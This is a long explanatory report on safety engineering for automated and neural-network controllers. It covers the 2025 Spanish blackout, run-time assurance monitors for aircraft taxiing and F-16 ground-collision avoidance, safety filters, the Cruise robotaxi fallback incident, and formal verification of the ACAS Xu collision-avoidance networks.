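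The regulator, CNMC, now has the awkward task of deciding on penalties for a blackout that its own rules contributed to. It had confirmed that voltages up to 435 kV were permissible on occasion. Red Eléctrica had asked in 2020 for a new rule that would let renewable plants control the voltage, but CNMC approved it only in June 2025, about six weeks after the blackout.

CNMC's most serious cases are against Red Eléctrica's parent company Redeia, the utility Iberdrola and a company called ANAT, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) reports that the first fines it has proposed are for minor infringements and cannot exceed €600,000. In October 2026, CNMC expected to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s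 *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026).

### What has changed in Spain

According to Red Eléctrica (2025), the new rule lets renewable plants respond to the voltage and gives those that do priority when the operator decides which plants may run. The first 24 plants received authorisation in October 2025. pv magazine reports that, to qualify, a plant must be able to absorb or supply at least 30 Mvar of reactive power per 100 MW of its maximum output. That is about one and a half times what a plant at full output absorbs at a power factor of 0.98, and a qualifying plant can vary the amount as the voltage changes.

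The service is voluntary, and plants have joined gradually. By mid-February 2026, 365 installations had applied and 74 had qualified, with a combined capacity of about 6,700 MW, according to pv magazine. Some were gas, hydroelectric or biomass plants, but even if all had been wind or solar, they would have made up only about a tenth of Spain's wind and solar capacity. In January 2026, CNMC also made permanent several temporary rules against abrupt voltage changes (Lardizabal, 2026, *Spain introduces new "Anti-Blackout" grid rules, reshaping the outlook for renewables*).

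Red Eléctrica has relied more on gas plants to stabilise the grid, which adds margin but costs money. CNMC cut the operator's incentive payment for 2025 by 84%, partly because of the increased use of gas, according to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026). In October 2026, CNMC also warned that nobody had ever fully tested the process for restoring power after a blackout (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

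### Why plant-by-plant checks are not enough

Suppose ten plants each disconnect if their voltage rises by more than 3 kV, and each disconnection raises the voltage at the others by 2 kV. An inspector who checks the plants one by one will find that any of them can disconnect safely, because the other nine still have 1 kV to spare, and that a general rise of 1.5 kV disconnects nothing. But if both happen together, the voltage rises by 3.5 kV and the nine remaining plants disconnect. The separate checks miss that the group cannot tolerate two ordinary events at once. Control loops with several small model errors have the same weakness.

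A test of the whole grid has to include timing and the effect of each plant on the others. The panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. In *The Race between Protection and Control*, Alalem Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha (2026) calculate how much fast-acting reactive power a grid needs to lower the voltage before the relays' delays run out. They write that control rooms have no tool for this.

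In one simulation, a large customer disconnects, the voltage jumps and ten plants shut down one after another. All ten still shut down with an extra 17 Mvar of absorption. With 48 Mvar from the plants' own controllers, the voltage falls enough to reset the first relay 28 milliseconds before it would have acted, and no plant disconnects. Across 108 dangerous events on four simulated grids, the calculated actions prevented every disconnection within the two seconds studied, provided that the relays waited at least 0.16 seconds and reset as soon as the voltage fell below their threshold. If a relay acts faster than the fastest controller can respond, as the one at Granada did, the reserve may not be enough, however large it is, and operators have to lower the voltage in advance or lengthen the relay's delay.

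The calculation also requires the voltage at each relay, which grid operators often do not measure. In the earlier study, Alalem Albustami and Taha considered an operator who has measurements only from the transmission side. That operator could not rule out a disconnection for 98% of the simulated plants.

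## A neural network steering an aircraft under a safety monitor

Run-time assurance adds a monitor and a fallback to a controller that nobody can fully trust. The relays that disconnected Spanish power plants in 2025 used the same two parts to protect equipment that its owners already trusted. Collins Aerospace, an American maker of aircraft electronics, demonstrated run-time assurance with a neural network that guides an aircraft on the ground. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the project used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota took part, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for some of the work.

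### The taxiing demonstration

A neural network is a long calculation whose numbers come from training on examples. This one estimated from camera images how far the aircraft was from the centreline of the runway or taxiway. A steering controller used the estimate to follow the line.

Aircraft software normally has to meet DO-178C, an industry standard under which developers show that a program does what its requirements specify and nothing else. Testers derive test cases from the requirements and record which parts of the code the tests exercise, because code that no test reaches may contain a function nobody asked for. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, explains that this check fails for a neural network because engineers cannot trace anything in its code to a requirement. The code is mostly multiplication and addition and runs in much the same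 way for every image, so a few tests can exercise nearly all of it, even though the network's behaviour depends on the trained numbers. Cofer did not consider formal proofs about the network itself ready to replace this check.

Collins therefore accepted that the network might contain surprises and surrounded it with conventional software. Three monitors estimated the distance from the centreline without using the network:

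- The GPS monitor added up the aircraft's velocity, as measured by satellite, to track its position. It was the preferred source.
- The vision monitor found the centreline in the camera image with ordinary edge and pattern detection. It took over when GPS was missing or less accurate, and it also corrected the GPS monitor's position.
- The inertial monitor added up measured accelerations, starting from the best earlier estimate. It was the last resort, since small errors grow quickly: an error of 0.01 m/s² puts the estimate 2 metres off after 20 seconds and 18 metres off after a minute.

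A selector chose the monitor with the highest confidence at each moment. The vision monitor and the network both depended on camera images, so a dirty lens could have caused both to fail, but it would not have affected the GPS monitor.

The fallback controller had three commands: normal, slow and halt. It used both the aircraft's position and where it would stop if it braked. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway. A fourth monitor checked whether the camera image resembled the training data and helped determine when the aircraft could resume after an intervention. The team generated the selector and the fallback logic from formal specifications, along with proofs that they were correct.

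For the tests, the team deliberately trained defective networks. One was trained only on morning images and guided the aircraft at four in the afternoon. Another was trained only on afternoon images and guided it at noon. Both times, the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The project's conference paper, *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), concludes that the design can maintain safety despite defects in the network. The tests support this for a defect the team chose, but a few runs cannot establish how often the monitors would miss a problem.

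Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because the critical quantity is a single distance that other instruments can measure. The network is still useful because steering an aircraft smoothly along a line takes more accuracy than detecting that it is about to leave the pavement.

### Simplex and the standard ASTM F3269

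The design follows the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues named in 1998. Simplex is the form of run-time assurance in which a switch gives full control to either the main controller or the fallback. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace its history in *ASTM F3269* and quote a later summary of the idea, "using simplicity to control complexity".

A Simplex monitor needs no information about how the main controller works. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that verifying the monitor therefore becomes no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the verification when that controller changes. This is a large advantage for learned controllers, because a monitor that checks only the aircraft's position remains valid after further training, although it may intervene more often. The advantage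 depends on the monitor staying fixed, and some designs update its model during use.

ASTM F3269 is a 2017 industry standard for applying this approach to unmanned aircraft. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the work on its second edition, which includes examples for other aircraft. One example, from an FAA specialist, is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a trusted fallback takes over, and the pilot can disconnect both.

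Most of the standard's requirements apply to the trusted parts. If a function is critical enough to need the highest level of assurance, the monitor, the switch and the fallback must all meet that level. Trusted software must also check any unverified data before they use it. The fallback can perform worse than the main controller, but it must work everywhere the main controller operates. For every combination of conditions, such as speed and sensor range, designers need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must develop it or prohibit operation under those conditions.

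Designers must also decide when to return control to the main controller. If it regains control as soon as the danger passes, it may cause the same danger again, and the two controllers can alternate rapidly, which engineers call chattering. A latched switch avoids this by keeping the fallback in control until a separate condition is met, such as a person's approval.

### The latest moment to brake

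A car approaching a wall shows how a monitor decides when to switch. At speed v and deceleration a, the car takes v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it travels v²/(2a). At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and 8 m/s², this is 25 metres. The monitor can leave the main controller unrestricted until the car is 25 metres from the wall, when it has to brake.

Real monitors and brakes take time to respond. If the total delay is τ, the car first travels another v·τ, and the rule becomes

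distance > v·τ + v²/(2a)

A delay of half a second adds 10 metres, for a total of 35 metres. At twice the speed, the car needs 120 metres to stop, because the distance it travels during the delay doubles and the braking distance quadruples.

Even this rule assumes that the car keeps a constant speed during the delay. If the main controller accelerates at 3 m/s² for that half-second, the car reaches 21.5 m/s and needs 39.3 metres in all to stop. The rule also depends on the braking deceleration, a. If a wet road allows only 4 m/s² and the monitor switches at 35 metres, the car hits the wall at about 14 m/s.

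### Safe sets

A car 10 metres from the wall at 20 m/s has not hit anything, but nothing can now prevent the collision. The safe set excludes such states. With instant brakes, it consists of all combinations of distance and speed for which

h = distance − v²/(2a)

is zero or more. From every state in a safe set, at least one available command keeps the process in the set, so a controller that always chooses such a command never causes the harm.

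In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues test a simple switching filter on a pendulum that a motor balances upright. The pendulum has a mass of 2 kg and a length of 1 metre, and it may lean by up to 0.3 radians, or 17 degrees. The motor's maximum torque of 3 newton-metres can hold it still only up to about 8.6 degrees. If it is at rest beyond that angle, it will fall past the limit whatever the motor does. In the test, the motor was commanded to apply full torque one way and then the other for six seconds. The filter kept the pendulum within its limits, but it chattered (switched rapidly back and forth) and confined the pendulum to a small part of the permitted range.

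For complicated processes, engineers often cannot calculate the safe set's boundary in advance. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback from the current state and check that it ends in a state known to be safe. For a car, this can be a standstill, but an aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circle that it can fly indefinitely. Errors in the model affect the result more as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

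### Three ways to enforce a safe set

A safety filter adjusts the main controller's commands to keep the process in its safe set. Ideally it would make the smallest possible changes over all future time, but it cannot calculate them without the future commands. Wabersich and colleagues compare three practical approximations.

**Hamilton-Jacobi reachability** calculates a value V for every state. V is the closest the process will ever come to harm if the controller acts as well as possible while disturbances are as bad as possible. The safe set consists of the states where V is zero or more. For a car moving towards the wall with no disturbances, V is h, the distance that would remain after full braking. The method finds the largest possible safe set, but a computer generally has to solve an equation for V backwards in time on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, a car with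 a distance and a speed needs 10,000 points, while a drone with three position and three speed variables needs a trillion.

**Control barrier functions** limit how fast the process may approach the boundary. Designers choose a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and require

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

for some positive constant α. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. At each instant, the filter looks for the command u that solves

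minimise (u − u_wanted)², subject to ∇h(x)·f(x, u) ≥ −α·h(x) and the limits on u.

Here u_wanted is the main controller's command, x is the state, and f(x, u) is the state's rate of change under command u. The left side of the inequality is therefore dh/dt.

For the car, u is the acceleration and the inequality becomes

u ≤ a·(α·h/v − 1)

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and α is 0.5 per second. At 65 metres from the wall, it may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 50 metres it must brake at 3 m/s² or more, and at 25 metres it must brake at the full 8 m/s². Because the filter increases the braking gradually, it avoids the chattering that a simple switch would cause. If α were 1, the car could still accelerate at up to 2 m/s² at 50 metres, so α determines how early the filter intervenes.

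The method fails if h doesn't account for the limits of the brakes. Suppose h requires the car to stay at least one second's travel from the wall. At 20 m/s, the boundary is 20 metres from the wall, and a car that reaches it must brake at 20 m/s² to avoid crossing it. The brakes can't deliver that, so the optimisation has no solution.

**Predictive filters** plan ahead, as model predictive control does. At each step, the filter searches for a series of commands that would bring the system to a state known to be safe, such as a standstill, without breaking any limit on the way. The first command in the series must be as close as possible to the main controller's command. If the filter finds no new plan at the next step, it can continue with the previous one, which still leads to safety if the model was accurate.

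| Method | Model and disturbances | Actuator limits | If no safe action exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Needs a full model and a bound on disturbances | Part of the calculation of V | V is negative, and the best command can only limit the violation |
| Control barrier functions | Needs the current rate of change; disturbances require an extra margin | Designers must allow for them when choosing h | The optimisation has no solution unless designers permit a violation at a penalty |
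| Predictive filters | Needs accurate forecasts; disturbances require stricter limits along the plan | Part of every plan | No valid plan exists, and an old plan helps only if it is still accurate |

In their basic form, all three methods also assume accurate measurements of the state. A filter that relied on the false angle-of-attack readings in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents could have pushed the nose down, as the aircraft's own software did.

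### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used run-time assurance in its F-16 fighters since 2014. The untrusted controller is the pilot, who may lose consciousness in a hard turn or focus so closely on a target that they fail to notice the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When that path comes within a safety buffer of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

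In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. *In the Seat With AGCAS* (Jaros, 2016) quotes an account in which the aircraft was diving at about 55 degrees when Auto GCAS took over at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying a working aircraft into the ground. Counting saves requires judgement, though there is little doubt when a pilot is unconscious in a steep, fast dive. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* describes three incidents involving a different version of the system on the F-22. The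 Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin is sure of only one.

Earlier F-16s had six warning systems, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the accident rate per flight hour did not change. A warning cannot help an unconscious pilot, and some warnings came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off. Auto GCAS's developers therefore ranked its requirements in an unusual order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions.

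To define interference, researchers in 1995 asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They concluded from the results that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts within the 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would just scrape the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In the 2016 dive, 1.5 seconds corresponded to about 1,350 feet of altitude.

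Jaros quotes a pilot from a test squadron who recalled three unwanted activations in 1,000 flight hours, though this is one squadron's recollection and not a measured rate for the fleet. Pilots also complained about activations while firing at ground targets, mostly when they approached too slowly and at a shallow angle, or too fast and steeply. The standard for false activations is still demanding, because one pilot told researchers that a single one would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

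The system does not activate during landing or refuelling, at very low speed or after a failure in equipment it relies on. Pilots can also interrupt it. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes a member of an earlier test programme who saw an aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude because of a 0.3-second override. The developers gave up some protection so that pilots would leave the system switched on. Aviation Week reported in 2026 that the US Navy will also begin fitting the system to its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

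### Filters that are themselves learned

Auto GCAS can rely on a terrain map and a well-understood aircraft. For a robot in a kitchen, engineers may have neither an exact model nor a formula for the harm. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, trained a filter on camera images to stop a robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag or knocking over objects. They trained one network to predict how a scene would develop, then used its predictions to approximate the Hamilton-Jacobi value V. This extends filters to side effects that are hard to write down, but the safe set is an estimate that can be wrong.

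A learned filter can miss a real danger or raise a false alarm. The acceptable rate of each depends on the task. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS, where false alarms are harmful, with lift doors, which should reopen whenever somebody might be in the way.

Error rates that look small can still be too high. A filter that checks for danger ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 100,000 raises a false alarm, the filter interrupts about every three hours. To match the test squadron's three unwanted activations in 1,000 hours, it could be wrong only about once in 12 million checks. (Errors in successive checks often coincide, so the true requirement would be somewhat looser.)

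Missed dangers are harder to count because they should be rare. If a filter passes n independent random tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Ten thousand successful tests therefore show only that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. To support the FAA's one-in-a-billion limit by testing alone, engineers would need about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure.

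These estimates also assume that the filter will meet the same mix of situations in use as in testing. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) notes that dangerous edge cases are rare in training data and that conditions change over time. A main controller that trains with the filter in place can also learn to reach states that the filter wrongly treats as safe, if those states help it meet its objective. Random tests would seldom include such states.

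### When the fallback causes the harm

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but also hit her, and then stopped. Its software classified the impact as a side collision, so the taxi began to pull over, as its designers had intended after such a collision. The woman was under the taxi, which dragged her about 20 feet.

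Pulling over is usually sensible, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Hess and colleagues describe how safety standards for automated driving require a fallback that brings the vehicle to a minimal-risk condition when it can no longer operate normally. But whether a manoeuvre reduces risk depends on the situation. In the wall example, a stationary car is in the safe set and can pull over without leaving it. Once the state includes a person under the car, even a slow movement is dangerous. A correct proof that the car could pull over without hitting other traffic would not have helped the woman under the car.

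The fallback is also a controller with an objective, and it can have side effects of its own. How much this matters is clear from the risk formula that Hess and colleagues take from the standards:

risk = rate of hazardous behaviour × P(critical event) × P(nobody and nothing controls it) × P(severe harm)

A filter mainly reduces the chance that a critical event goes uncontrolled. Suppose a controller behaves hazardously once in 100 hours, one in 100 of these episodes becomes critical, and half of the uncontrolled events cause severe harm. If the fallback fails in one critical event in 1,000, severe harm occurs about once in 20 million hours. If the fallback is the wrong action in one critical event in 20, severe harm occurs about once in 400,000 hours, even if the fallback always works as designed.

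One response is to choose an action acceptable in every situation the sensors cannot rule out. After an impact with an unidentified object, this usually means staying still. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that a car would stay still after a collision like the one in San Francisco. But a car that stops on a railway crossing after a collision also needs to move, so sometimes no single action is safe in every possible situation.

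Designers can also provide several fallbacks. A related Air Force system for preventing collisions between aircraft considers nine manoeuvres, and the new edition of ASTM F3269 allows different monitors to recommend different responses. This helps if the sensors can distinguish the situations that call for each response. In San Francisco, a better choice of manoeuvres would not have helped because the software misclassified the impact.

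A latched switch could keep the car stationary until a person has looked at the scene and released the switch. This adds human judgement where the software's information is poor, and it has little downside if the car can safely wait. Waiting for a person would be far too slow for an F-16 in a dive.

The remaining option is to restrict where the system operates, so that even a crude fallback does little harm. The German Aerospace Center used this approach in ALAADy, a study of unmanned cargo aircraft that fly low over unpopulated land. If an aircraft leaves its permitted area, the monitor ends the flight before the aircraft reaches people. Hess and colleagues stress that nobody can list every situation in an open environment such as city traffic, but ALAADy's designers mainly needed to know where people live.

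## Proving limits for an aircraft collision-avoidance network

A run-time monitor can limit what a neural network does even if no one understands the network. Engineers can also try to prove a limit on the network itself before it flies. Cofer did not consider such proofs ready for the taxiing system in 2020, but by then researchers were already attempting them on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

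### From a cost to a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu tracks a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, and issues an advisory every second. The networks cover its five horizontal advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn either way at 3 degrees per second. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) lists the seven numbers that determine the choice: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

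The designers calculated the best advisory for each situation with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of an encounter:

cost of an advisory = immediate cost + expected cost of the best advisory one step later

The objective penalizes collisions heavily and alerts that disrupt the flight much less. If the penalty for a collision were 1,000 times the penalty for an alert, an alert would be worthwhile whenever it reduced the chance of a collision by more than one in 1,000. A controller built only to avoid collisions would make unnecessary turns as a side effect, but here the designers included those turns in the objective.

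The resulting table took hundreds of gigabytes. The designers reduced it to 120 million situations with five scores each, or just over 2 gigabytes, by dropping entries where the scores changed smoothly. Modern computers can hold that much, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues wanted a version under 120 megabytes for existing equipment. They trained a 2.4-megabyte neural network to imitate the table. It was 50 times slower than the table, so they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical times and five previous advisories. Together these were slightly faster than the table.

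In 10 million simulated encounters, the table allowed about 1,472 near mid-air collisions and the first set of small networks allowed 1,846. After two changes to the training, the networks allowed 1,451. That is 21 fewer than the table, a difference that could well be chance, so the networks appear to have been about as safe as the table in these simulations. They reversed the direction of a turn more often, in 3.1% of encounters compared with 2.7% for the table.

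Storage remained a problem after the prototype. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports that the horizontal tables still take up several gigabytes, and proposes storing them as a compact network of yes-or-no questions instead. Engineers can inspect every entry in a table, which is part of its appeal. A neural network also gives an answer for each of the infinitely many points between the entries, so nobody can inspect all of its answers individually.

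### Writing a tolerance as a checkable statement

To prove something about a network, engineers must first state it as a range of inputs and a condition on the output. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten such properties for the ACAS Xu networks. Their third covers an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching:

- The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
- The intruder's direction is within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
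- Its heading differs from the aircraft's own by at least 3.10 radians, so it is flying in almost the opposite direction.
- The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

For every combination of inputs in these ranges, "clear of conflict" must not have the best score.

This requirement is weaker than it looks. The aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so if they are at the same height, they are less than a second from passing or colliding. A strong turn changes the heading by less than 3 degrees in that time. The property rules out an absurd answer, but a network could satisfy it and still warn far too late.

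Requirements that extend over time need a different notation, such as signal temporal logic (STL). STL combines inequalities with the operators G ("always") and F ("eventually"), each of which has a time window. If d is the distance between two aircraft in feet, one possible requirement is:

G[0,50] (d ≥ 500) and G[0,30] F[0,20] (d ≥ 2000)

The aircraft must stay at least 500 feet apart for 50 seconds. During that time, they must never spend 20 seconds in a row less than 2,000 feet apart.

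STL also measures how comfortably a recorded flight meets the requirement. This number is called its robustness. For d ≥ 500 it is d − 500. "Always" takes the smallest value in its window, "eventually" takes the largest, and "and" takes the smaller of its two parts. Here is a short recording:

| Time in seconds | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in feet | 5,000 | 2,600 | 900 | 1,400 | 3,100 | 5,600 |

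The smallest distance is 900 feet, so the 500-foot rule has a robustness of 400. For the 2,000-foot rule, the largest distances in the windows that start at 0, 10, 20 and 30 seconds are 5,000, 2,600, 3,100 and 5,600 feet. The smallest of these is 2,600, so this rule has a robustness of 600. The robustness of the whole requirement is the smaller of the two, 400, so every distance could have been 400 feet shorter without breaking it. If the closest distance had been 450 feet, the robustness would have been −50 and the flight would have failed the requirement.

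Robustness is a safety margin in this sense, but only at the recorded moments. Fast aircraft can meet and separate in the ten seconds between two measurements.

### Interval bounds and case splitting

The ACAS Xu networks consist of units that add up weighted numbers from the layer before and apply the function ReLU(z). This function returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with one input x, two ReLU units and one output y:

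a = ReLU(x)

b = ReLU(−x)

y = a + b

The paper describes the output as identical to the input, which is true of these equations only when x is not negative, as in the range the paper checks. Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1 and y must never exceed 1.5.

The quickest method calculates the range of each value in the network from the ranges of its inputs. Since x lies between −1 and 1, so does −x, and both a and b lie between 0 and 1. Their sum, y, then lies between 0 and 2, a range too wide to prove the requirement. The range is too wide because the method treats a and b as independent, when y could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time.

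Case splitting restores it:

1. If x is between 0 and 1, then −x is not positive, so b is 0 and y is between 0 and 1.
2. If x is between −1 and 0, then a is 0 and y is again between 0 and 1.

These cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1 and the requirement holds. Within each case the network is a linear formula, which also makes violations easy to find. If the requirement were y ≤ 0.8, the formula for the positive case, y = x, would give a counterexample such as x = 0.9.

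Each of the 45 networks has 300 ReLU units, so splitting every unit in one network would produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Their program, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard method for solving linear inequalities. It temporarily allows the ReLU equations to be violated, repairs them one by one, and splits a unit only after repairing it five times. After Reluplex had split about a tenth of the units, the bounds often determined whether each remaining unit was active or inactive.

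Newer solvers split less because they start with better bounds. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never exceeds the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. These linear bounds keep x in the formula instead of replacing it with a range, so the x terms cancel when the bounds are added. The sum is exactly 1, which proves the example without any splitting.

### What Reluplex proved and refuted

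| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: for a distant and much slower intruder, the cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unresolved | 110 hours for the proofs |
| 2: in similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| 3: no "clear of conflict" for an approaching intruder straight ahead | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
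| 4: the same for a slower intruder straight ahead, flying away | 42 | All proved | 3 hours |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10: the expected advisory in particular situations | 1 each | All proved | 89 hours |
| 7: no strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | Unresolved | |
| 8: only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" after a weak left turn with large vertical separation | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

Katz and colleagues judged the 35 failures of property 2 acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is now far away, and the property had not allowed for this. Their explanation is plausible, and failed proofs often expose badly written requirements. But it is also a convenient conclusion to reach once the result is known, so in a real certification somebody independent of the designers should confirm it.

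The failure of property 8 reflected a real fault in the network, which disagreed with the original table on the counterexample input. Earlier simulations had shown signs of the problem. The researchers planned to retrain the network, but retraining changes its weights, and a proof applies only to the weights used in it. They would therefore have to repeat every proof about that network.

The time a proof takes also depends on the range of inputs it covers. In another test, Katz and colleagues checked whether an advisory stayed the same when each input shifted slightly. For one starting point, the proof took six seconds for shifts of up to 0.01 and four hours for shifts of up to 0.1.

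### Solvers in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare their solvers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP, which includes 186 checks of the ten ACAS Xu properties. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three solvers completed all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per check, proving 139 and refuting 47. One of the three, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45 checks. Reluplex, on different hardware, had taken about ten days in total on a smaller set and left five checks unresolved. Engineers can now reasonably repeat every proof after retraining a network of this size, but a network that kept learning in flight would still change between checks.

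The ACAS Xu networks have only about 13,000 parameters each. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, also proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, with an average of 20 minutes allowed for each. These properties concern small changes to particular pictures, affecting anywhere from one pixel to every pixel, so the proofs cover a very small part of what the network might encounter. Size is a poor guide to difficulty, since the same solver completed only 63% of the checks on a set of smaller image networks that the organisers chose to be hard.

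Solvers are programs too and can be wrong. Eight of the 13 in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, including the winner, which gave one. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code.

This way of counting errors probably misses some, because the organisers reject a claimed proof only if another solver finds a valid counterexample. A solver called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties of two image networks, while no other solver reported more than 123. Those proofs may be correct, but the designers of that test had removed most of the properties with known counterexamples, so a mistaken proof would be hard to detect. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

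### From one decision to the closed loop

Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories. After each one, the aircraft turns and the situation changes. The next advisory may come from a different network, because the previous advisory helps select the network. To prove that two aircraft never collide, engineers must track every possible state of both aircraft over time.

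A reachability tool starts with the set of all states the encounter could begin in, calculates which advisories the network could give there, and moves the whole set forward by one step. If the network would advise a left turn in one part of the set and no turn in another, the tool has to track the results of both. It repeats this until the encounter is over and checks that no set contains a collision.

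Small losses of precision accumulate. Suppose a controller halves an error at every step by adding a correction of −0.5 times the error. If the error starts between −1 and 1, it lies between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step. A tool that doesn't track how the correction depends on the error will add the error's range, −1 to 1, to the correction's range, −0.5 to 0.5, and get −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, the true error is at most 0.001, but the calculated bound is 58. Good tools preserve such dependencies, as the linear bounds did in the small network, but this takes more computation.

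*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) describes an attempt to prove the closed loop safe by working backwards. The researchers rounded the network's inputs to a grid, so that the network behaved like a large lookup table, and then traced which starting states could lead to a collision. The method was fast enough to cover all valid starting states and speeds. The researchers found many near mid-air collisions, even with perfect sensors and perfectly executed turns, so they could not prove the system safe. These near-collisions also occurred with the original, unrounded network, and some involved more extreme speeds than those found by random simulation.

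So networks that provably satisfied properties 3 and 4 could still guide an aircraft into a near-collision. The result does not establish that the compression caused the near-collisions, since the table also allowed them in the simulations by Julian and colleagues, and the networks were an early prototype. But it does show that proofs about single decisions can establish little about the safety of the whole system.

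Engineers can sometimes avoid following sets through time by training a second network to describe a safe set and proving that, from every state in that set, the controller keeps the process inside it. The 2026 competition included 12 such problems, with two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Three solvers completed all 12, taking about a minute and a half per problem. A related set of 80 problems concerned the stability of a small drone with six state variables. Two solvers completed all 80 in less than half a minute each, and no other solver proved any.

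### Rounding errors, wrong models and missing requirements

Most proofs assume that a network's arithmetic is exact, but computers round their results. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the last digit. So adding −16,777,216, 16,777,216 and 1 from left to right gives 1, but adding the last two numbers first gives 0. Two chips that add in different orders can produce different outputs from the same network, and this can change which advisory is chosen when two have nearly equal scores.

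In 2025, the competition's organisers found counterexamples that broke a requirement on one machine but not on another. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* therefore gives two sets of results. The organisers counted 62 incorrect answers when they accepted only exact violations, and 495, mostly from one solver, when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth. The count rose because more counterexamples contradicted claimed proofs under the looser rule.

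Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that works only within a small tolerance earns points but cannot overturn another solver's proof. The same problem can therefore count as both proved and refuted. This happened at least once in a set of 50 cruise-control problems, where one solver received credit for proving 34 and two others for refuting 17. Engineers can avoid this ambiguity by proving a stricter requirement, for example that the forbidden advisory loses by more than the largest possible rounding error. Reluplex regularly checked its accumulated rounding error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result.

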